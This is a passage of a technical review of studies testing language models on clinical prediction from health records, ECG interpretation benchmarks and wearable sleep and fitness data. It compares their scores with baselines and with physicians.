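In *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025) instead used a small language model, either Llama 3 8B or Qwen2.5 14B, to summarise each patient's history with a focus on a particular outcome. A trained classifier then took the summary as input. In one example, where the outcome was pancreatic cancer, Qwen picked out a blocked bile duct and a bile duct infection from a long list of events and rated the risk as moderate, and the patient did develop the cancer.

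The rival models used counts of diagnoses and drugs, grouped into 388 categories, with the past year counted separately from everything earlier. The comparison covered eight outcomes in EHRSHOT, a collection of records from Stanford. With each patient's earliest prediction date, the counts had the highest AUROC on five outcomes and the summaries on three. With the latest date, readmission was too rare to include. Of the seven remaining outcomes, the counts had the highest AUROC on four, the summaries on two, and CLMBR, a model trained on sequences of patient events, on one. This is a respectable result for such small language models, but neither the counts nor the written histories contained laboratory values, so it is evidence more about interpreting a medical history than about interpreting measurements.

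Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, used the same Stanford collection with laboratory values included and obtained a clearer advantage. In their main method, GPT-5 mini examines the records of 40 patients, half of whom had the outcome, and writes a rubric, a set of instructions for what to extract from every record. It then fills in the rubric for each patient, a text model turns the completed rubric into an embedding, and a logistic regression makes the prediction. In a second method, GPT-5 mini writes an interpretive summary of each patient instead of using a shared rubric.

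The team's made-up case of a 72-year-old woman shows the difference most clearly. Her sodium has fallen from 138 to 134 and then 131 mmol/L, and she started hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic, 12 days ago. The rubric lists the three sodium results with their dates and the drug with its dose. The interpretive summary adds that this type of drug lowers sodium most in the first week or two and concludes that her risk is raised. A third version keeps the summary's facts but removes the interpretation.

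| What the final classifier receives | AUROC with 10 patients per class | AUROC with all training data |
|---|---|---|
| Event counts | 0.594 | No more than 0.725 |
| Output of CLMBR, trained on 2.57 million patients | 0.597 | 0.725 |
| Embedding of the plain written record | 0.609 | 0.699 |
| Rubric written without seeing any patients | 0.632 | 0.751 |
| Rubric written after seeing 40 patients | 0.649 | 0.763 |
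| Summary of relevant facts only | 0.662 | 0.737 |
| Interpretive summary with the interpretation removed | 0.687 | 0.770 |
| Interpretive summary | 0.701 | 0.772 |

These are averages over 15 tasks, including five that involve predicting whether an upcoming laboratory result will be abnormal. "All" the data means at most about 2,600 cases per task.

The clearest evidence of transfer is the rubric that GPT-5 mini wrote without seeing any patients, using only the task description and its general knowledge. With the same embedding model and type of classifier, the rubric outperformed the plain record by 0.023 with 20 training patients and by 0.052 with the full set. Wang and colleagues found a similar ability in Gemini when they asked it to choose the relevant variables itself. Its average AUROC on MIMIC-III was 0.656 with its own selection and 0.657 with every variable.

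Interpretation added less. Removing it lowered the score by 0.014 with 20 patients and by 0.002 with all the data. Demirel and colleagues attribute the first drop to the loss of prior knowledge that helps when data are scarce. This is plausible, but the uncertainty ranges for the two scores with 20 patients, 0.687 and 0.701, overlap. The summary without interpretation also benefits from GPT-5 mini's judgement, since the model chose the facts while assessing the risk. Most of the advantage over the plain record seems to come from finding the relevant facts among thousands of events.

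Once GPT-5 mini has produced a rubric, a program can fill it in without further calls to a language model. A program written by GPT-5.2 scored 0.756 with all the data, slightly below the 0.763 of the version that used GPT-5 mini for every patient. When another program converted the completed rubrics into a table for XGBoost, the resulting system outperformed every other method on the laboratory tasks. In that system, code reads the measurements and XGBoost learns their weights from patient data, so medical text contributes only the choice of what to look for.

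### Forecasting sodium and potassium

Language models have also forecast laboratory values directly. In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) had five models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, predict hospital patients' blood levels three hours after a drip of potassium or concentrated salt solution ended. The prompt gave the dose, 15 facts about the patient from before the treatment, and a paragraph on what influences the result from UpToDate, a reference work for doctors.

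The team sorted the predicted and actual values into clinical categories, such as below, within and above the normal range, and scored the match with a weighted F1, where 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.79 to 0.89 for potassium and 0.74 to 0.81 for sodium. These scores are hard to judge without a simple baseline, such as predicting no change in the level. If 85 per cent of the results were normal, a program that always predicted "normal" would score about 0.78.

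A second experiment gives better evidence that the forecasts were useful. Hospitals sometimes want to know how a different dosing policy would have worked, but their records show only what happened at the doses patients received. Mandyam and colleagues used the language models to estimate what would have happened at other doses, and added these estimates to the real data. When the records came from patients on low doses and the policy used high ones, the error in the estimated value of the policy fell by up to 83 per cent for potassium and 49 per cent for sodium. When the records came from women and the policy was based on the treatment of men, who received similar doses, the estimates made little difference. The comparison was with a linear regression that had to extrapolate from low doses to high ones, so it was easy to improve on. Still, this pattern would be expected if text knowledge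 helps most where the patient data have a gap.

Shin and Kim also tested two models on predicting whether a patient's next sodium result would be low. Neither model had been trained on this question. Qwen3 1.7B reached an AUROC of 0.556, while GLoC-EHR, which is built on the same language model but had learned from patient records, reached 0.657. Training on patient records can therefore also help with new questions, at least compared with using a very small language model alone.

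### How both results can hold

Bigan and Dufour's language models beat conventional models trained on only 10 or 20 solved cases, but in the tests on hospital records, conventional models trained on thousands of cases beat the language models. The amount of training data explains much of the difference, since prior knowledge from text helps less when there are more patients to learn from.

Demirel and colleagues' results show how the ranking changes with the amount of training data on a single set of tasks. With no training examples, GPT-5 mini averaged 0.644, beating event counts, CLMBR and plain embeddings, which each scored around 0.60 with 20 training patients. With the full training data, CLMBR reached 0.725 and plain embeddings 0.699, both above GPT-5 mini's zero-shot score. Local data became more useful than GPT-5 mini's general knowledge somewhere between 20 and about 2,600 training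 patients.

Some outcomes also depend on how a particular hospital works. Whether a patient stays for eight days, for example, may depend on the local supply of nursing home places, which textbooks don't cover. When Shin and Kim moved a version of GLoC-EHR from the Boston records to the Stanford ones without retraining, its AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.93 for death, from 0.87 to 0.76 for a long stay and from 0.80 to 0.64 for readmission. Differences in coding and in how often patients return probably caused some of the loss. But the three outcomes fall in the same order as in the zero-shot results in Boston, where Llama was good at predicting death, mediocre on long stays and close to chance on readmission. The patterns a model can learn from text seem to be largely those that hold in any hospital.

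CLMBR's results fit this account too. Its 2.57 million training patients came from the same source as the Stanford test data. With all the training data, it scored lower than the rubrics on average but higher on the three outcomes that depend most on hospital routine: transfer to intensive care, long stays and readmission.

A model that relies on text is also at a disadvantage when the record is only weakly related to the outcome. Textbooks describe strong relationships, such as the one between high lactate and death from sepsis. Readmission, however, depends on many small influences, and authors rarely quantify these, though a conventional model can estimate them from thousands of patients. Neither approach works if the record contains almost no information about the outcome. For example, every method that Demirel and colleagues tried for predicting abnormal chest X-rays scored near 0.60.

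The language models in these comparisons were often small or old. Shin and Kim's paper appeared in October 2026, but its zero-shot models were Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model. Gao and colleagues used models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The studies by Wang and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues tested leading models, but only from 2025 or earlier. None of these studies used a leading 2026 model to make the predictions.

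Newer models may well be better at predicting death, sepsis or the next sodium result, where more medical knowledge and more careful reasoning could help. For readmission and length of stay, larger models brought only small gains in Wang and colleagues' test, so a better model alone is less likely to close the gap. It would still lack information about how a particular hospital decides when to discharge patients, unless the prompt included that information or enough past cases.

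## Step-by-step tests on heart recordings

A model given a raw ECG has to do all the reading itself, whereas most tests on hospital records supply named values, or even words such as "high", which leave little to read. Researchers can also score reading and inference separately on ECGs, because the waves have standard names, software can measure them, and textbooks list the findings that support each diagnosis.

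### One diagnosis in four steps

*ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is an exam of this kind with more than 6,400 cases and 17 diagnoses. The recordings come from PTB-XL, a public German collection, and MIMIC-IV-ECG, from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV.

Each case opens with a direct question, such as whether the ECG suggests complete left bundle branch block. In this condition, the fibres that carry the signal to the left lower chamber do not conduct. That chamber activates late, and the QRS complex lasts longer than 120 ms. Whatever the model answers, the exam then takes it through the evidence, with four steps for each finding:

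1. Choose the criterion to check from a list. The first one here is the duration of the QRS complex.
2. Say whether the finding is present in this recording.
3. Locate it. Depending on the finding, the model picks the leads that show it, a stretch of time that contains it, or the range its measurement falls in.
4. Decide whether the diagnosis is confirmed, ruled out, or needs further findings.

One route to the diagnosis has four findings.

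| Finding | What the model has to locate | Correct decision at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Prolonged QRS complex | A stretch of time and a range, such as 140 to 150 ms | Further findings needed |
| Deep downward waves in leads V1 and V2 | A stretch of time | Further findings needed |
| Entirely upward QRS complex in the leads facing the left side of the heart | The leads and a stretch of time | Further findings needed |
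| A notch in the upward wave in those leads | The leads and a stretch of time | Diagnosis confirmed |

This route has 19 questions, and the average case has about 11. A chain counts as complete only if every answer is correct. A model that got 95 per cent of questions right would answer all 19 correctly 38 per cent of the time, if its mistakes were independent.

The exam therefore has two other scores. The first, depth, is the average number of steps the model passes out of four. After a mistake, the exam records how many steps the model passed, supplies the correct answers and moves on to the next finding. For the second score, which measures inference alone, the model receives all the true findings and makes only the final decision.

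The reference answers come from software. A neural network marks the waves, code measures them and turns the measurements into findings, and logic diagrams checked by three specialists turn the findings into a diagnosis. The team kept a recording only if this diagnosis matched the recording's label in the collection, and left out noisy recordings and borderline ones, such as one with a PR interval of 205 ms. The exam is therefore easier than everyday practice in this respect.

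The team's test of its wave detection is weak evidence of the measurements' precision, because it counted a boundary as correct if it was within 150 ms of an expert's mark, while most of the answer ranges for QRS duration are 10 ms wide. Better evidence is that two physicians who took the exam without seeing the software's output chose the reference range in 93 to 100 per cent of the measurement questions.

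### How models and physicians scored

The table gives percentages for PTB-XL. The two physicians, a general practitioner (A) and a specialist in internal medicine (B), answered a sample of 73 cases, one for each route through the diagrams.

| | First diagnosis correct | Final decision correct, true findings supplied | Complete chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67.67 | 85.73 | 6.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.72 | 91.96 | 6.84 |
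| Hulu-Med 32B, a medical model | 57.13 | 99.29 | 2.89 |
| ECG-R1, trained on ECGs | 85.86 | 22.60 | 6.42 |
| Random answers | 49.65 | 33.70 | 0.24 |
| Physician A | 86.30 | 72.60 | 56.16 |
| Physician B | 86.30 | 89.04 | 71.23 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were only moderately better than guessing at the first diagnosis, but they usually made the right final decision once they had the true findings. On the physicians' 73 cases, Gemini got 94.52 per cent of these decisions right, more than either physician. The physicians may have lost marks for reasonable judgements, since a doctor might confirm a diagnosis before checking every item in the diagram. If decisions made too early are not penalised, Gemini's share of complete chains on all the PTB-XL cases rises only to 11.28 per cent.

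The scores for each type of question, on the same 73 cases, show where the chains broke.

| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | Physician A | Physician B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the criterion | 96.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Is the finding present? | 61.0 | 89.6 | 93.4 |
| Which leads show it? | 68.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| Which stretch of time shows it? | 53.3 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Which range is the measurement in? | 36.4 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
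| Confirm, rule out or continue? | 67.0 | 86.8 | 92.3 |

Gemini identified what to look for almost as well as the physicians did. It did poorly at determining whether the finding was present, a yes-or-no question on which guessing would be right about half the time. This difference would be expected if models learn the criteria for a diagnosis from medical text but not how to find them in a trace.

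The multiple-choice format does not explain the failures, because Gemini completed 6.32 per cent of chains when it had to state times and measurements itself. Poor image quality probably does not explain them either, because the physicians worked from the same rendered images, though a model may process an image at a lower resolution than a person sees. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both date from December 2025, so current models may read ECGs better than these scores suggest.

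### The same questions without the right ECG

Oh and colleagues repeated the exam with no ECG and then with an ECG from a patient with a different diagnosis. The table again uses PTB-XL data.

| Model | ECG supplied | First diagnosis (%) | Depth (0 to 4) | Complete chains (%) | Final decision, true findings supplied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Correct | 63.72 | 2.08 | 6.84 | 91.96 |
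| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 55.12 | 1.88 | 2.50 | 93.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Another patient's | 55.54 | 1.85 | 5.35 | 91.60 |
| ECG-R1 | Correct | 85.86 | 1.79 | 6.42 | 22.60 |
| ECG-R1 | None | 50.06 | 1.51 | 0.39 | 15.82 |
| ECG-R1 | Another patient's | 54.15 | 1.51 | 3.44 | 17.06 |

The first diagnoses fell to near chance, so both models had been using the recording for those. But depth hardly changed, and Gemini got almost as far through the steps with no ECG as with the right one. A depth of about 2 therefore doesn't prove that a model detected the findings. A model can get the first point from textbook knowledge. It can also guess some later answers, because the exam gives the correct answers about earlier findings, and a patient with a prolonged QRS complex is more likely to have the other signs of a bundle branch block.

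Gemini also completed 5.35 per cent of chains when given another patient's ECG, only 1.5 percentage points fewer than with the correct one. Many of these were probably short chains for patients without the condition. If neither recording shows the finding, "absent" is the right answer for both. Even the small share of chains completed with the correct ECG therefore overstates how often Gemini read it correctly.

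### Why supplied findings make the last step easy

By the final decision, the prompt lists every relevant finding with its location and measurement. The model only has to recognise that a prolonged QRS complex, deep downward waves in V1 and V2 and a notched upward wave on the left indicate left bundle branch block. This is a written textbook question, and Gemini answered such questions correctly 93.29 per cent of the time without any ECG. Its high score on the final decision is therefore good evidence that it can infer a diagnosis from written findings, but it provides no evidence that Gemini can read those findings from an ECG.

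ECG-R1 appears to show the reverse. Its developers trained this 8-billion-parameter model on ECGs, including recordings from both collections in the exam. It made the best first diagnoses, then scored below chance when given all the true findings. Most of this drop seems to come from the model often choosing "further findings are required" when nothing remained to be found, rather than from a loss of medical knowledge.

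In a separate experiment, Oh and colleagues allowed only "yes" or "no" as answers. ECG-R1 then reached about 90 per cent accuracy when it had most or all of the findings. It still gave the forbidden third answer, which counted as an error, to 5.6 per cent of these PTB-XL questions and 8.5 per cent of the MIMIC ones. The team notes that showing the third option caused the whole gap would take an experiment that changed nothing else. Still, a model that didn't know the criteria could hardly have scored 90 per cent. ECG-R1 seems to have kept the knowledge but lost some of its ability to follow unfamiliar instructions.

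### Checking free explanations with code

Fixed questions specify what a model should look for. In practice, a model usually writes its own explanation, and judging it requires checking whatever claims it contains. Xu and colleagues built ECG_ReasonEval to do this, scoring reading and inference separately.

To score reading, Claude Opus 4.5 splits an explanation into claims, such as "the gaps between beats are irregular", and writes code to test each one against the signal. The code uses wave positions marked by a separate neural network. Each claim is labeled as verified or not.

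The team measured the checker's errors on cardiologists' notes, most of whose claims should be true. The checker verified 83.0 per cent of the claims, and it verified every claim in 66.9 per cent of the notes. The team then made the notes false by reversing the descriptions, for instance by changing "ST elevation" to "ST depression". The checker still verified every claim in 12.4 per cent of these altered notes.

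Physicians reviewed the failures in a smaller set of notes. They traced 63 per cent to errors in marking the waves, some of them tiny. In 17 per cent, the code was right and the cardiologist's note was wrong. For example, one note reported a short PR interval that the reviewers considered normal. The checker depends on a strong language model. With the older Claude 3 Haiku in place of Opus 4.5, it fully verified only 24.4 per cent of the notes.

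Xu and colleagues then tested models on four tasks: diagnosis codes from MIMIC-IV, and questions about diagnosis, rhythm and waveform shape from ECG-QA, a collection built on PTB-XL. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received plots, had the most consistent reading scores. The code verified every claim in 15 to 16 per cent of Gemini's explanations, compared with 66.9 per cent of the cardiologists' notes.

Even that comparison may exaggerate the gap, because a longer explanation has more chances to fail. Between 63 and 67 per cent of Gemini's individual claims passed. If claims passed or failed independently, an explanation with four or five claims would pass in full about 12 to 18 per cent of the time, close to Gemini's result. The cardiologists' pass rate of 66.9 per cent would fit notes with about two claims each. The per-claim rates are a fairer comparison and still differ clearly, at roughly 65 per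 cent for Gemini and 83 per cent for the cardiologists.

To test inference, the system removes the diagnosis from the explanation and searches a database of diagnostic criteria for the closest matches. The score is the share of the top matches that belong to the patient's true diagnosis. When physicians wrote the criteria, the top match was correct about 80 per cent of the time. Gemini's best result was on the rhythm questions, where 48 per cent of the top five matches for its explanations were correct.

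Final accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with the inference score and only 0.18 with the reading score. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a model can classify ECGs well without reading them correctly. The low correlation with reading supports that view, but the difference between the two correlations is partly due to the scoring. Final accuracy and the inference score both depend on the true diagnosis, so some correlation between them is built in. A model that misreads a trace and reasons soundly from the misreading gets a low inference score. It would get a high one if it guessed the right disease and recited that disease's textbook features.

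The same problem complicates the comparison between plots and raw numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 received the recordings in both forms.

| Task | Final accuracy (%), numbers → plots | Inference score (%), numbers → plots | Claims verified (%), numbers → plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV diagnosis codes | 16 → 22 | 15 → 21 | 66 → 56 |
| ECG-QA diagnosis | 18 → 22 | 17 → 20 | 55 → 59 |
| ECG-QA rhythm | 15 → 20 | 22 → 25 | 61 → 57 |
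| ECG-QA waveform shape | 14 → 21 | 9 → 21 | 53 → 52 |

Plots improved the answers on all four tasks, but the claims about the signal became less accurate on three of them. A plot may help models recognise the overall pattern of a disease without helping them measure the waves. All these accuracies are low, partly because the questions have many possible answers.

### Explanations invented after the answer

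In the clearest case of a right answer with a false reason, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed a heart attack but cited "deep Q waves" and "deep QS complexes" that were absent from the recording. It also stated the diagnosis before the evidence. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model probably chose the label and then invented a justification.

The case alone can't prove this. Claude might have misread the trace, seeing Q waves that weren't there, and reached the right answer by luck. The experiments with missing ECGs, which used other models, give broader support. In those experiments, the first diagnosis depended on the recording, but progress through the detailed steps barely did. This is consistent with the models forming an overall impression from the ECG and filling in the details from medical knowledge. Editing the recording would be a more direct test. If removing one feature changed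 the diagnosis but not the stated reasons, those reasons could not be the full explanation.

Training can teach a model to explain in this way. For *OpenTSLM*, the developers gave GPT-4o a plot and the correct answer, and asked for an explanation that led to that answer. The small models then learned from these explanations. GPT-4o was bad at reading such plots, with an F1 score of 4.8 on sleep stages, so it may often have described what the answer implied instead of what the plot showed. Oh and colleagues make the same criticism of several other ECG models. They add that a language model grading the results usually compares one generated text with another, without checking either against the ECG.

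A motion-sensor example shows how weak the link between a model's explanation and its answer can be. *LOTUS* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares the outputs of its own signal model and OpenTSLM on the same recording. The first 360 characters of the two explanations were identical, but one model answered "sitting" and the other "standing".

If explanations describe the signal badly, writing them could also make the answers worse. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Lapras*, tested this on small models that take signals directly as input. They fine-tuned each model in three ways: to answer at once, to write an explanation first, or, in their own method, to do the intermediate reasoning in internal vectors instead of words. The ECG task used data from Oh and colleagues' exam, and the table gives accuracy in per cent.

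| Model | Direct answer | Written explanation first | Internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatTS 7B | 81.65 | 59.25 | 85.23 |
| OpenTSLM 1B | 71.07 | 65.47 | 73.56 |
| SLIP 1B | 71.38 | 72.01 | 82.74 |
| ITFormer 0.5B | 52.57 | 50.70 | 53.81 |

Written explanations lowered accuracy for three of the four models, most of all for ChatTS. Poor training examples probably didn't cause this, because the team built the ECG explanations from the exam's correct step-by-step answers. A model trained on accurate explanations can still write inaccurate ones about a new recording.

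To find where the errors arise, Chen and colleagues cut explanations off after each sentence and recorded SLIP's answer. On sleep stages, by the end of the part describing the signal, accuracy was 17 points lower with the model's own sentences than with reference ones. The gap remained through the reasoning that followed, which suggests that the error comes from reading the signal. Shin and Kim also found that written reasoning hurt predictions from hospital records, but there the findings were already in words and the likely problem was extreme probabilities.

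A model that reasons in vectors does not produce reasoning text that a doctor could check. Chen and colleagues can translate the vectors into readable fragments, and their published examples resemble sensible explanations, but this does not show that the fragments describe the signal correctly. The number of reasoning steps also made little difference for ECGs. SLIP scored 81.65 per cent with one vector and 82.74 per cent with six, so the task may depend mostly on recognising a pattern.

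### Signals as digits and signals through an encoder

Instead of giving general models plots or digits, researchers can train a language model on signals. Models given signals as digits did badly in early zero-shot tests, but some of the scores reflect output format more than interpretation. In OpenTSLM's tests, the small models that repeated their input or started counting scored zero on ECG questions, while GPT-4o answered 28.8 per cent correctly from digits and 33.3 per cent from plots. In Do and colleagues' later test, Qwen2.5 7B scored 3.3 per cent on true-or-false questions about general time series, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

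Format may also explain part of OpenTSLM's large lead on sleep stages, where the best F1 scores were 69.9 with an encoder and 9.1 with a text-only model given the data as digits. That text-only model's accuracy was 24.2 per cent. Do and colleagues report that always choosing the most common stage would score about 45 per cent on their version of the test, so the text-only model seems not to have learned the task.

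Do and colleagues repeated the comparison in October 2026, using the same base models and training datasets for every method. The table shows percentage accuracy on sleep stages, with a column for each of OpenTSLM's two ways of passing the encoded signal to the language model.

| Base model | Digits, fine-tuned | OpenTSLM, signal among the words | OpenTSLM, extra layers | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
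| Gemma 3 270M | 64.14 | 65.12 | 68.01 | 70.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 70.65 | 72.58 | 66.99 | 77.10 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 34.84 | 70.54 | 45.27 | 77.20 |

With the two Gemma models, digit input came within about 4 points of the better version of OpenTSLM. The encoder's large advantage reappeared only with Qwen. On ECG questions, the fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B did better with digits (35.24 per cent) than with either version of OpenTSLM (21.66 and 32.48). Encoders still use much less memory on long recordings, but the original gap of 60 points greatly overstates their advantage in accuracy.

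LOTUS, Do and colleagues' own model, did better by learning to predict the next stretch of a signal before it learned to answer questions. It was clearly using the sleep recordings, because its accuracy fell from 70.5 to 45.2 per cent when the team replaced them with noise or zeros. Always choosing the most common sleep stage would give the same 45.2 per cent. Its ECG scores were still modest, at 32 to 38 per cent.

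LOTUS can still give a faulty explanation for a correct answer. In one ECG example, it correctly reported a low T wave, the small wave that follows the QRS complex, in lead I. The wave was 0.10 millivolts high, lower than in nine of the other eleven leads. LOTUS first wrote that the wave was smaller than in the other leads, but then cited low T waves across the leads to support its conclusion.

### ECG-LLM and what its training adds

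In *ECG-LLM*, Selivanov, Jungmann and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with an ECG encoder on a much larger set of 679,112 recordings from 186,409 patients. They generated more than 5 million questions and answers from ECG measurements, reports, heart scans and other clinical information. Once trained, the model needs only the ECG and a question as input.

ECG-LLM correctly answered 76.7 per cent of yes-or-no questions about PTB-XL recordings. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 67.7 per cent, and the best earlier model in the comparison scored 74.6 per cent. ECG-LLM did extremely well on some conditions with a distinctive shape, and it answered every PTB-XL question about complete left bundle branch block correctly. It scored only 67 per cent on first-degree heart block, which depends on the length of the PR interval, so it was still weak on exact intervals even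 after training on hundreds of thousands of ECGs.

Its most striking results are for heart problems that an ECG does not show directly. For 5,442 patients who also had an ultrasound scan of the heart, the model predicted from the ECG alone whether certain abnormalities were present. It found 75 per cent of the patients with a thickened wall of the left lower chamber, and 79 per cent of those it flagged did have one. Its F1 score was 0.77, compared with 0.47 for a simple classifier on the same encoder. For a narrowed aortic valve, the scores were 0.67 and 0.21. The model did much worse on rare problems such as fluid around the heart, for which 94 per cent of its positive answers were wrong.

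The simple classifier is a weak baseline because it could only compute a weighted sum of a fixed encoder's outputs. F1 also depends on where each system sets its threshold. A gap this large between systems using the same encoder needs to be confirmed on patients from another hospital. If it is confirmed, it will mainly show the value of paired data. ECG-LLM's training included ECGs matched with scan results, so it could learn relationships that textbooks describe only roughly. This is learning from measurements, with the answers given in language, so it is weak evidence of transfer from medical text.

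For their main results, Selivanov and colleagues scored ECG-LLM's final answers and written reports, not the intermediate steps. A language model scored the reports by comparing them with a reference diagnosis without looking at the ECG, a method that Oh and colleagues criticise. When the team supplied no recording, ECG-LLM declined to diagnose and asked for one, passing one basic check that many general models fail when images are missing.

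### Whether signal training preserves medical knowledge

A model that reads signals well still needs medical knowledge to interpret them. In one of Xu and colleagues' cases, OpenTSLM correctly reported inverted T waves but did not link them and the tall QRS complexes to a thickened left chamber. It scored between 7 and 21 per cent for inference on the ECG-QA tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 27 and 48 per cent. OpenTSLM's best reading score was on questions about waveform shape, which mostly require describing the signal. Every claim was verified in 30 per cent of its explanations for those questions.

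Its five cardiologist reviewers were more favourable, rating 92.9 per cent of 84 explanations correct or partly correct. In their more detailed ratings, 65.5 per cent were positive about pattern recognition and 62.5 per cent about clinical reasoning. The highest share, 85.1 per cent, was for using the patient's context, such as age, which the prompt supplied in words. Some reviewers were consistently more generous than others.

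OpenTSLM's weak inference could mean that signal training damaged its medical knowledge, or that it never had much. The second explanation is at least as likely, because the base models are small (270 million to 3 billion parameters) and the version with extra layers leaves the original language model unchanged. Asking the same medical questions before and after signal training would distinguish between the two explanations.

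Further training can erase skills. When Do and colleagues trained OpenTSLM on five datasets in sequence, as its developers had done with three, accuracy on an earlier task dropped to zero in eight cases. Mixing the tasks during training largely prevented this. The model got worse at answering questions about signals, so the results show a risk to medical knowledge but don't measure whether any was lost.

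On the same questions about the physicians' PTB-XL cases, ECG-R1 chose the right criterion 85.2 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 for GEM, another ECG model, and 96.2 for Gemini 3 Flash, a general model. A model trained on ECGs can therefore have good medical knowledge, but the training brought little improvement in detailed reading. ECG-R1 was better than Gemini at identifying whether a finding was present (73.1 per cent against 61.0), but it chose the right stretch of time in only 25.7 per cent of questions, about half as often as Gemini.

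## Wearable data judged by experts and by outcomes

Code can check many claims about an ECG because the waves have standard definitions. There is less agreement about what a month of watch data means, such as whether a bedtime that shifts by two hours is a problem. Researchers have therefore asked experts to rate models' written interpretations of wearable data, or had the models predict something measured separately, such as a person's answers to a sleep questionnaire.

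Expert ratings and outcomes can disagree. Suppose a model writes that someone sleeps six hours a night, which is less than recommended, and probably feels tired. A sleep doctor might give this the top score, because the number is right and the inference is reasonable. But if the person reports feeling rested, the prediction is wrong.

### Early predictions from watch data

Liu and colleagues' 2023 tests of PaLM included several predictions of this kind. The model had to predict whether a Fitbit user reported feeling stressed, or how they scored on a depression questionnaire, from their steps, sleep and heart rate. It also had to estimate the calories a person burned by recalling a standard intensity value for each activity, such as 3.5 for walking and 8.5 for running, and combining it with the person's weight and the duration. Textbooks contain these values and the formula, but no comparable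 formula for turning a step count into a stress level.

*Health-LLM* (Kim, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models on 10 tasks from four public datasets. One prompt gave a person's averages over 14 days: 812 steps, 97 calories burned, a resting heart rate of 66.54, 487 minutes of sleep and a mood of 3 out of 5. The model had to predict the person's readiness for exercise on a scale from 0 to 10.

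Adding context to the prompt improved results by up to 23.8 per cent, and health knowledge was especially useful. In the readiness task, this knowledge was a short definition of readiness as dependent on activity, recent sleep and heart rate variability (how much the gaps between heartbeats vary). The prompt contained no figure for heart rate variability, so the model could not have used the definition as a complete formula, but it may have helped by explaining what the scale meant. If models do better when given such facts, they either had not learned them from text or did not apply them unprompted.

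Fine-tuning helped more consistently. The team's fine-tuned model, HealthAlpaca, had the best result on 8 of the 10 tasks in a comparison that included the much larger GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Training on the tasks therefore seems to have helped more than the larger models' broader knowledge. However, four of the tasks used data from only 16 people. If the same people appeared in both the training and test data, HealthAlpaca could have learned their individual habits.

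Both studies also included the person's mood in some prompts. Someone who reports a low mood is more likely to report stress, so a model could predict stress fairly well without interpreting the watch's measurements.

According to *Bridging neuroscience and AI* (2025), a survey of the field, XGBoost, a conventional machine learning method, was more accurate than GPT-4 and a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 at detecting sleep stages and sleep quality from brain activity and movement.

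### Exams and case studies

Google's Personal Health Large Language Model (PH-LLM) is especially informative because its developers evaluated it with both expert ratings and predictions. *A personal health large language model for sleep and fitness coaching* (Belyaeva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a version of Gemini fine-tuned to interpret daily summaries of sensor data. It scored 79 per cent on sleep medicine exam questions, compared with 76 per cent for a sample of experts, and 88 per cent on fitness questions, compared with 71 per cent for the experts.

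*Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model* (Cosentino, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and longer account of the same work, shows that fine-tuning contributed little to these exam scores. The base model, Gemini Ultra 1.0, had already scored 77 per cent on the sleep exam and 88 per cent on the fitness exam.

The researchers also created 857 case studies from real users' data, 507 about sleep and 350 about fitness. They used 757 of them to develop PH-LLM and kept 100 for the final ratings. In a sleep case, the answer had to describe the person's sleep, suggest possible causes of any problems and recommend changes. In a fitness case, the answer had to assess whether the person was ready to exercise that day.

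For each of the 100 cases, one expert wrote an answer without help from a model. Another expert then rated that answer, PH-LLM's answer and the original Gemini's answer from 1 to 5. On sleep, the human answers averaged 4.75, PH-LLM's 4.61 and Gemini's 4.51. These differences are small but statistically significant. On fitness, the ratings of neither model's answers differed significantly from those of the experts' answers.

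Fine-tuning mainly helped PH-LLM mention more of the relevant data and knowledge when describing a person's sleep and its possible causes, but it did not significantly improve the model's recommendations. The sleep experts beat PH-LLM on the case studies but not on the exam, which suggests that knowing sleep medicine and interpreting one person's sleep are partly separate skills.

### What the expert ratings can establish

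The six sleep experts who rated the answers had advanced degrees and 4 to 46 years of experience, and the seven fitness experts had 4 to 25 years. Their scoring guide had 12 questions about each part of an answer and 3 about the whole, including whether the answer cited incorrect data, such as a figure from the wrong period, and whether its important interpretations contained errors. Because the raters were instructed to check claims against the data, their ratings are more informative than a general impression of quality.

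The experts seem to have had little time for detailed checks. Each sleep case required 39 ratings for each of three answers, or 117 in total, and the main group of raters averaged 27 minutes per case. That is about 14 seconds per rating, including the time to read the answers and the data. An expert could notice many errors in one careful reading, but would struggle to check every figure against a 29-day sleep log.

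The sample answers that Cosentino and colleagues published contain mistakes that a check would reveal:

| Figure in PH-LLM's answer | PH-LLM's interpretation | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep efficiency (the share of time in bed spent asleep) of 86% | "Slightly below" the recommended 85–90% | 86% is within the range |
| Training load of 346 in the past week, against a typical 235 | "Relatively consistent" over the month | The latest week was 47% higher |
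| Average sleep score of 76 | "Generally poor" sleep quality | The prompt defined 60 to 79 as fair |

In each of these examples, PH-LLM drew the wrong conclusion from a usable number, so a rater who checked only the numbers would have missed the error. The examples do not show how often PH-LLM made mistakes.

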